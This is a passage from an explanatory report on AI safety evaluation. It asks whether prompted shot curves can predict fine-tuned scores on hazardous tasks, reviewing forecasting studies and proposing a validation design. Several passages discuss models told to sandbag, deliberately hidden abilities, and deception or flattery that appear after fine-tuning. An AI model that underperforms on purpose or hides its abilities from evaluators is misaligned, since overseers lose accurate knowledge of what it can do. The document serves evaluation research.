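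Even experts working directly with a model may fail to get the most from it. Teams of specialists attempted difficult biology projects with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the teams also had operational problems that Anthropic traced to its products and tools and not necessarily to the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring such help directly by comparing people who use a model with people who don't, and varying factors such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. A fine-tune that adds ten points on a benchmark may have a small or large effect on what a person can do with the model.

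### What a direct comparison would need

To find out whether demonstrations can replace fine-tuning on dangerous tasks, a developer would have to take a model that doesn't refuse, choose a hazardous benchmark, and use the same examples to measure both a shot curve and a fine-tuned score. None of the studies discussed so far does all of this. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a helpful-only model on hazardous domains but did not put demonstrations in the prompt. They also trained on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so those questions could no longer serve as a fair test. Niyigaba and colleagues used both methods and tested on WMDP, but they told their models to sandbag and gave them only five demonstrations. Arora and colleagues' shot curves for harmful behaviour reflected willingness more than competence.

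Without such a comparison, the gap between the two methods on hazardous tasks is unknown. It could resemble the 8 to 13 points on BIG-Bench Hard, the near-tie on simple word tasks, or neither. A developer therefore has no basis for a correction factor and cannot assume that prompted scores rank models correctly for biological risk. The cybersecurity result for gpt-oss suggests that fine-tuning sometimes adds very little, but it comes from one model and one training effort.

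The comparison would also need more test questions than some hazardous benchmarks contain. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA has 108. If a developer used half of them as demonstrations and tested the model on the rest, a score of 45 per cent would have a standard error of almost seven points. The developer could easily miss a gap as large as the 8.4 points between prompting and fine-tuning on the 27B Gemma model.

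## Forecasting studies: predicting fine-tuned ability before fine-tuning

An in-context test could replace fine-tuning even if the two scores differed, as long as a developer could calculate the fine-tuned score from the in-context one. Multiplying by a constant factor did not work even within the Gemma-2 family, but a formula that used the whole shot curve, or other measurements that need little or no training, might do better. Researchers have forecast fine-tuning results in several ways, but few have tried in-context scores as an input.

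### The emergence law

An early forecasting method used fine-tuning to predict prompted scores. On some tasks, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain level of general ability, and then start to improve. This pattern is called emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, wanted to predict where the improvement would begin, using only models that had not got there yet. They measured general ability by pretraining loss, L, which is a model's average error in predicting the next token and falls as models get better. They described the score on a task as

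score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement begins, and A is how fast the score rises after that.

Fine-tuning a model on the task raised E, so weaker models began to improve, and more training examples raised it further. The emergence law describes this shift for D training examples:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

Snell and colleagues fitted k, α and C to the results of many fine-tuning runs. They then set D to the number of demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, in effect treating the prompt as a tiny training set. From this they calculated the loss at which prompted models should start to improve.

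They tested the law on versions of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, saved at different stages of pretraining. The four tasks were MMLU, school mathematics, common-sense questions and judging whether sentences are grammatical. They fitted the law to the 3B versions, whose few-shot scores were at or close to chance, and checked it against the larger models. The predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the true loss on all four tasks. The predictions worked on MMLU for models trained with 4.3 times as much computation and on mathematics for models trained with 3.9 times as much, but on the other two tasks for only about twice as much.

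Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models to learn what stronger ones would do with a prompt. An evaluator has the opposite problem of predicting a model's fine-tuned score from its prompted score. Snell and colleagues' formula suggests why this is difficult. Suppose guessing scores 25 per cent, and scores start to improve when loss falls below 1.8 with a few-shot prompt but below 2.0 after fine-tuning, rising 10 points for each further drop of 0.1 nats. Models with losses between 1.8 and 2.0 would then all score 25 per cent when prompted, but anywhere from 25 to 45 per cent after fine-tuning.

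| Pretraining loss | Few-shot score, per cent | Fine-tuned score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 25 | 25 |
| 1.95 | 25 | 30 |
| 1.85 | 25 | 40 |
| 1.75 | 30 | 50 |

The first three models have the same few-shot score, so any formula based on that score alone would give them the same prediction, even though fine-tuning raises one of them to 40 per cent. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy might reveal progress earlier, but Snell and colleagues still found emergence with this measure on both benchmarks where they tried it.

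They saw the same shift on APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights each solved less than 0.2 per cent of the problems when prompted, and fine-tuning again made improvement begin in weaker models. They used the fitted law to predict that prompted models in this series would begin to improve at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

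An evaluator could use the same law to estimate a fine-tuned score, but fitting the law takes many fine-tuning runs. Pretraining losses are also comparable only between models trained on similar data in a similar way, which rules out most comparisons between different developers' models.

### Few-shot scores as predictors of rank

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, did use in-context scores as an input to their predictions. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model in 50 ways, varying the training objective, data mixture and data filtering. They then fine-tuned every version on three groups of tasks: common-sense reasoning, answering questions using retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 pairs of versions, they checked whether a measurement made before fine-tuning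 had picked out the one that did better afterwards, which guessing would do half the time.

| Pairs predicted correctly, per cent | Common sense | Retrieved documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Few-shot score on the same group of tasks | 57.3 | 76.6 | 46.7 |
| Few-shot score with retrieved documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |

Perplexity, like pretraining loss, ranks models by how well they predict ordinary text, and in Zeng and colleagues' study it did worse than guessing. The emergence law worked with pretraining loss because it compared models that differed mainly in size and amount of training. Zeng and colleagues held size constant and varied the training method, and a change in method can make a model better for fine-tuning but worse at predicting text from left to right.

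A few-shot score on the same kind of task predicted fine-tuned performance well only for questions with retrieved documents. If there are no ties, ordering a share q of pairs correctly corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of 2q − 1, so the correlations in the middle row are about 0.15, 0.53 and −0.07. The few-shot score with retrieved documents predicted fine-tuned performance on the other two groups better than their own few-shot scores did. This may be because a model this small answers so few questions from memory that its score is mostly noise.

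Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on five measurements, three of them few-shot scores, to predict which of two model versions would score higher after fine-tuning. On versions it had not seen, it was right for 73 to 75 per cent of pairs, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the best few-shot score alone. It was less reliable when the two fine-tuned scores were close. In-context scores clearly contain some information about fine-tuned rank. However, these prompts had only one or five demonstrations, and nobody has run the same test with a full shot curve or with large models.

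### Predicting a run from its data and first steps

Other forecasts rely on the training data and a brief trial of the training itself. For *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times with LoRA, using different versions of public instruction datasets. These versions had between 500 and 25,000 examples, and some contained deliberate errors. The researchers then trained a predictor to estimate each fine-tuned model's MMLU score from 24 inputs. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, how many near-duplicates it has and how low a probability the original model assigns to its text. The other ten come from a probe, a 100-step training run, and include how steadily the loss falls and how far the weights move.

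On 370 runs that the predictor had not seen, its typical error (the root of the mean squared error) was 1.47 points, and 95 per cent of its predictions were within three points. The other methods they tried had larger errors:

| Method | Typical error, points |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating the probe's loss | 7.43 |
| Perplexity of the original model on the data | 6.58 |
| The 14 dataset measurements alone | 3.50 |
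| The 10 probe measurements alone | 3.38 |
| Speed at which the probe's loss falls | 3.33 |
| ProxyLM, which uses smaller models' scores | 2.11 |
| TuneAhead | 1.47 |

None of the 24 inputs is an in-context score, so the experiment can't show whether one would have helped.

TuneAhead also compares datasets and settings for a single model, whereas a safety evaluator usually needs to compare models. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-0.5B, Luo and colleagues had to train new predictors on further fine-tuning runs. The errors rose to 5.02 and 3.75 points, which they attribute to having only 400 and 450 runs.

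Many of the runs went badly, with only 44 per cent of the test runs reaching 50 per cent on MMLU. In one run examined closely in the paper, the model scored 20.2, worse than guessing. The predictor may therefore succeed partly by recognising failed training, but someone worried about attackers needs to predict the best runs. If a developer completed only the runs that TuneAhead predicted would reach 50 per cent, it would miss 4 per cent of the runs that actually reach that score. At a threshold of 70 per cent, it would miss 16 per cent, although only about 11 test runs scored that high.

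### Predicting misbehaviour after fine-tuning

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict changes in behaviour instead of ability. They fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets of 1,000 examples each, and tested for 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattering the user. Each test had 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. They counted a misbehaviour as having increased only if the change was statistically significant and larger than the drift they expected from harmless training data.

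Their forecaster combines four inputs into a probability:

- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the new dataset pushes a model towards it, as judged by AI models that inspect the data
- the highest such score that the dataset gets for any misbehaviour
- how often the target model chose the misaligned answer before training.

They tested the forecaster on the five strongest models, paired with datasets it had not seen. Its AUC was 0.801, where guessing would give 0.5. Frontier models that read 100 of the training examples and made a forecast directly had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and an open model fine-tuned for forecasting reached 0.682. The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.134. This is a modest improvement on the 0.173 from always predicting 22 per cent,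 the share of test cases in which misbehaviour increased (95 of 426).

Chen and colleagues did not use the target model's behaviour with demonstrations in its prompt as an input. The closest input was its rate of misbehaviour before training, measured without demonstrations. That rate alone had an AUC of only 0.410, and removing it from the forecaster lowered the AUC from 0.797 to 0.782. They also put 100 training examples in the target models' prompts and asked the models to forecast their own behaviour after training, which gave an AUC of 0.448. This tests a model's prediction of training's effect, not how the examples change its answers.

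Since the forecaster's other three inputs do not depend on the target model, it mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting how a particular model will respond would require a stronger signal from that model. A shot curve might provide that signal. To test this, researchers could put the training examples in each model's prompt, ask the same 200 questions, and compare the results with the fine-tuning outcomes Chen and colleagues have already measured. The method might not work for every dataset, since prompts failed to reproduce some of the persona changes in Berczi and colleagues' experiments.

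Weaker models offer another source of evidence. When Chen and colleagues showed three frontier models how weaker models had changed after training on the same data, their AUCs rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. ProxyLM, the closest competitor to TuneAhead, also relies on smaller models. A developer might therefore learn more from fine-tuning a small model than from prompting a large one, but none of these studies compared the two.

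### A study that would validate the shot curve

To test whether shot curves predict fine-tuned scores, researchers would have to measure both on many models and tasks, fit a formula, and test it on models not used in the fitting. They could use 20 open-weight models from several developers and 30 tasks, each with 256 demonstrations and 500 test questions. The tasks should include short and long answers, and both facts and procedures, because the gap between in-context and fine-tuned scores varies greatly with the kind of task.

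Both methods would use the same demonstrations, as in Mosbach and colleagues' comparison, and any examples used to choose the fine-tuning settings would have to come from the same pool. For prompting, the researchers would record the score with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 demonstrations, repeat this with several random selections, and add a control with shuffled answers. For fine-tuning, they would search for good settings for each model and task. They would also try the combined method from the Gemma-2 experiments. On hazardous tasks, they would need helpful-only models or the two-by-two comparison that separates willingness from ability.

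Let S be the best prompted score, S₀ the score with shuffled answers, and g the gain between 64 and 256 demonstrations. A simple formula would be

predicted fine-tuned score = a + bS + c(S − S₀) + dg.

The researchers would fit a, b, c and d on 14 of the models, using only some of the tasks, and then predict the fine-tuned scores of the six strongest. Chen and colleagues held back their strongest models in the same way, because a developer usually has to judge a model more capable than those it has already studied. Their results also favour a simple formula. More flexible predictors did better on new datasets with the weaker models, but on the strongest models their AUCs were 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the simple formula.

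The study should report three results. One is the formula's prediction error in points, alongside the error of a simple baseline that predicts each model's score on a task from the average fine-tuned score of the 14 other models on that task. If the formula does no better than this baseline, the shot curve has not improved the prediction. Small-model fine-tunes and 100-step probes would be harder baselines to beat.

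Another measure is the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, calculated separately for each task because a formula can do well across all tasks just by reflecting which ones are easy. For example, Chen and colleagues' first input, how often a misbehaviour had increased in the past, gave an AUC of 0.713 over all the test cases but exactly 0.5 among cases of the same misbehaviour, so it was useless for comparing datasets.

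The result that matters most for safety is the rate of falsely low scores. With a danger threshold T,

rate of falsely low scores = (cases predicted below T that reach T) / (all cases that reach T).

Estimating this rate takes many dangerous cases. Even if the formula missed none, the researchers would need 59 cases at or above the threshold to be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate is below 5 per cent, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Six models and 30 tasks give 180 cases, so about a third would have to reach the threshold. In practice they would need more than 59, because errors on the same model tend to be correlated.

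A developer can lower the rate by adding a safety margin. If the errors average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, a developer who clears only models with predicted scores below T − 1.64σ would miss at most about 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. The margin would be 2.4 points with TuneAhead's error on its main model and about 8 with its error on Llama-3-8B.

The margin is too small if the errors are mostly in one direction, as they were in a related kind of forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied a method that scores how close a model comes to failure on each test prompt and extrapolates from the highest scores to the worst case in deployment. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word for all eleven language models tested.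 They explain that this can happen when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. A formula fitted only to honest models could fail in a similar way on one that sandbags, so the held-out models should include some with deliberately hidden abilities.

### What each test costs

Evaluators choose the in-context test partly to save computation, but it can easily use more than fine-tuning. If each of the 256 demonstrations has 400 tokens, the prompt is 102,400 tokens. Sending it with each of the 500 test questions means processing 51.2 million prompt tokens, not counting the questions.

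Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations needs fewer tokens. If the evaluator tries 15 settings, combining three step sizes with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 15 passes through the data, the search takes 99 passes, or about 10.1 million training tokens. Each training token takes roughly three times as much computation as a prompt token, because the forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, takes the same amount as in prompting, and the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, takes about twice that. The search therefore takes as much computation as about 30 million prompt tokens. Testing the chosen model adds very little, because the questions no longer come with demonstrations.

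Caching reverses the comparison because all 500 prompts begin with the same 102,400 tokens, which the evaluator can process once and reuse for every question. If each question has up to 400 tokens, the whole test requires processing at most about 0.3 million tokens.

| Method | Calculation | Cost in millions of forward-pass tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without caching | 500 × 102,400 | 51 |
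| Fine-tuning search | 3 × 99 × 102,400 | 30 |
| Prompting with caching | 102,400 + 500 × 400 | 0.3 |

These figures count every token equally, but the model must compare each question token with the 102,400 stored ones. In a typical model with seven billion weights, a question token therefore takes about five times as much compute as it would after a short prompt. Adjusting for this raises the cached test to about 1.3 million and the uncached one to about 150 million, so the ranking stays the same. Caching also makes a full shot curve practical if each shorter prompt is the beginning of the longest one, because the stored results cover them all and only the questions need processing again. The demonstrations must be reprocessed if their selection or order changes.

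Even the more demanding method takes little compute at this scale. For a model with seven billion weights, 30 million forward-pass tokens take about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, which a GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would finish in under 20 minutes. Fine-tuning 20 models of that size on 30 tasks would take about 180 GPU-hours, so a university group could run the validation study if it sticks to small models. Luo and colleagues' runs took about three GPU-hours each, mostly on larger datasets, while their 100-step probe took about eight minutes.

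Compared with a small supervised fine-tune, the in-context test mainly saves labour and removes the need for access to the weights. The evaluator does not have to set up training for each new model, search for good settings or work out why a run failed. The test saves a large amount of computation only when compared with long reinforcement learning runs, such as those OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss. None of these forecasting studies tried to predict the result of such a run from in-context scores.
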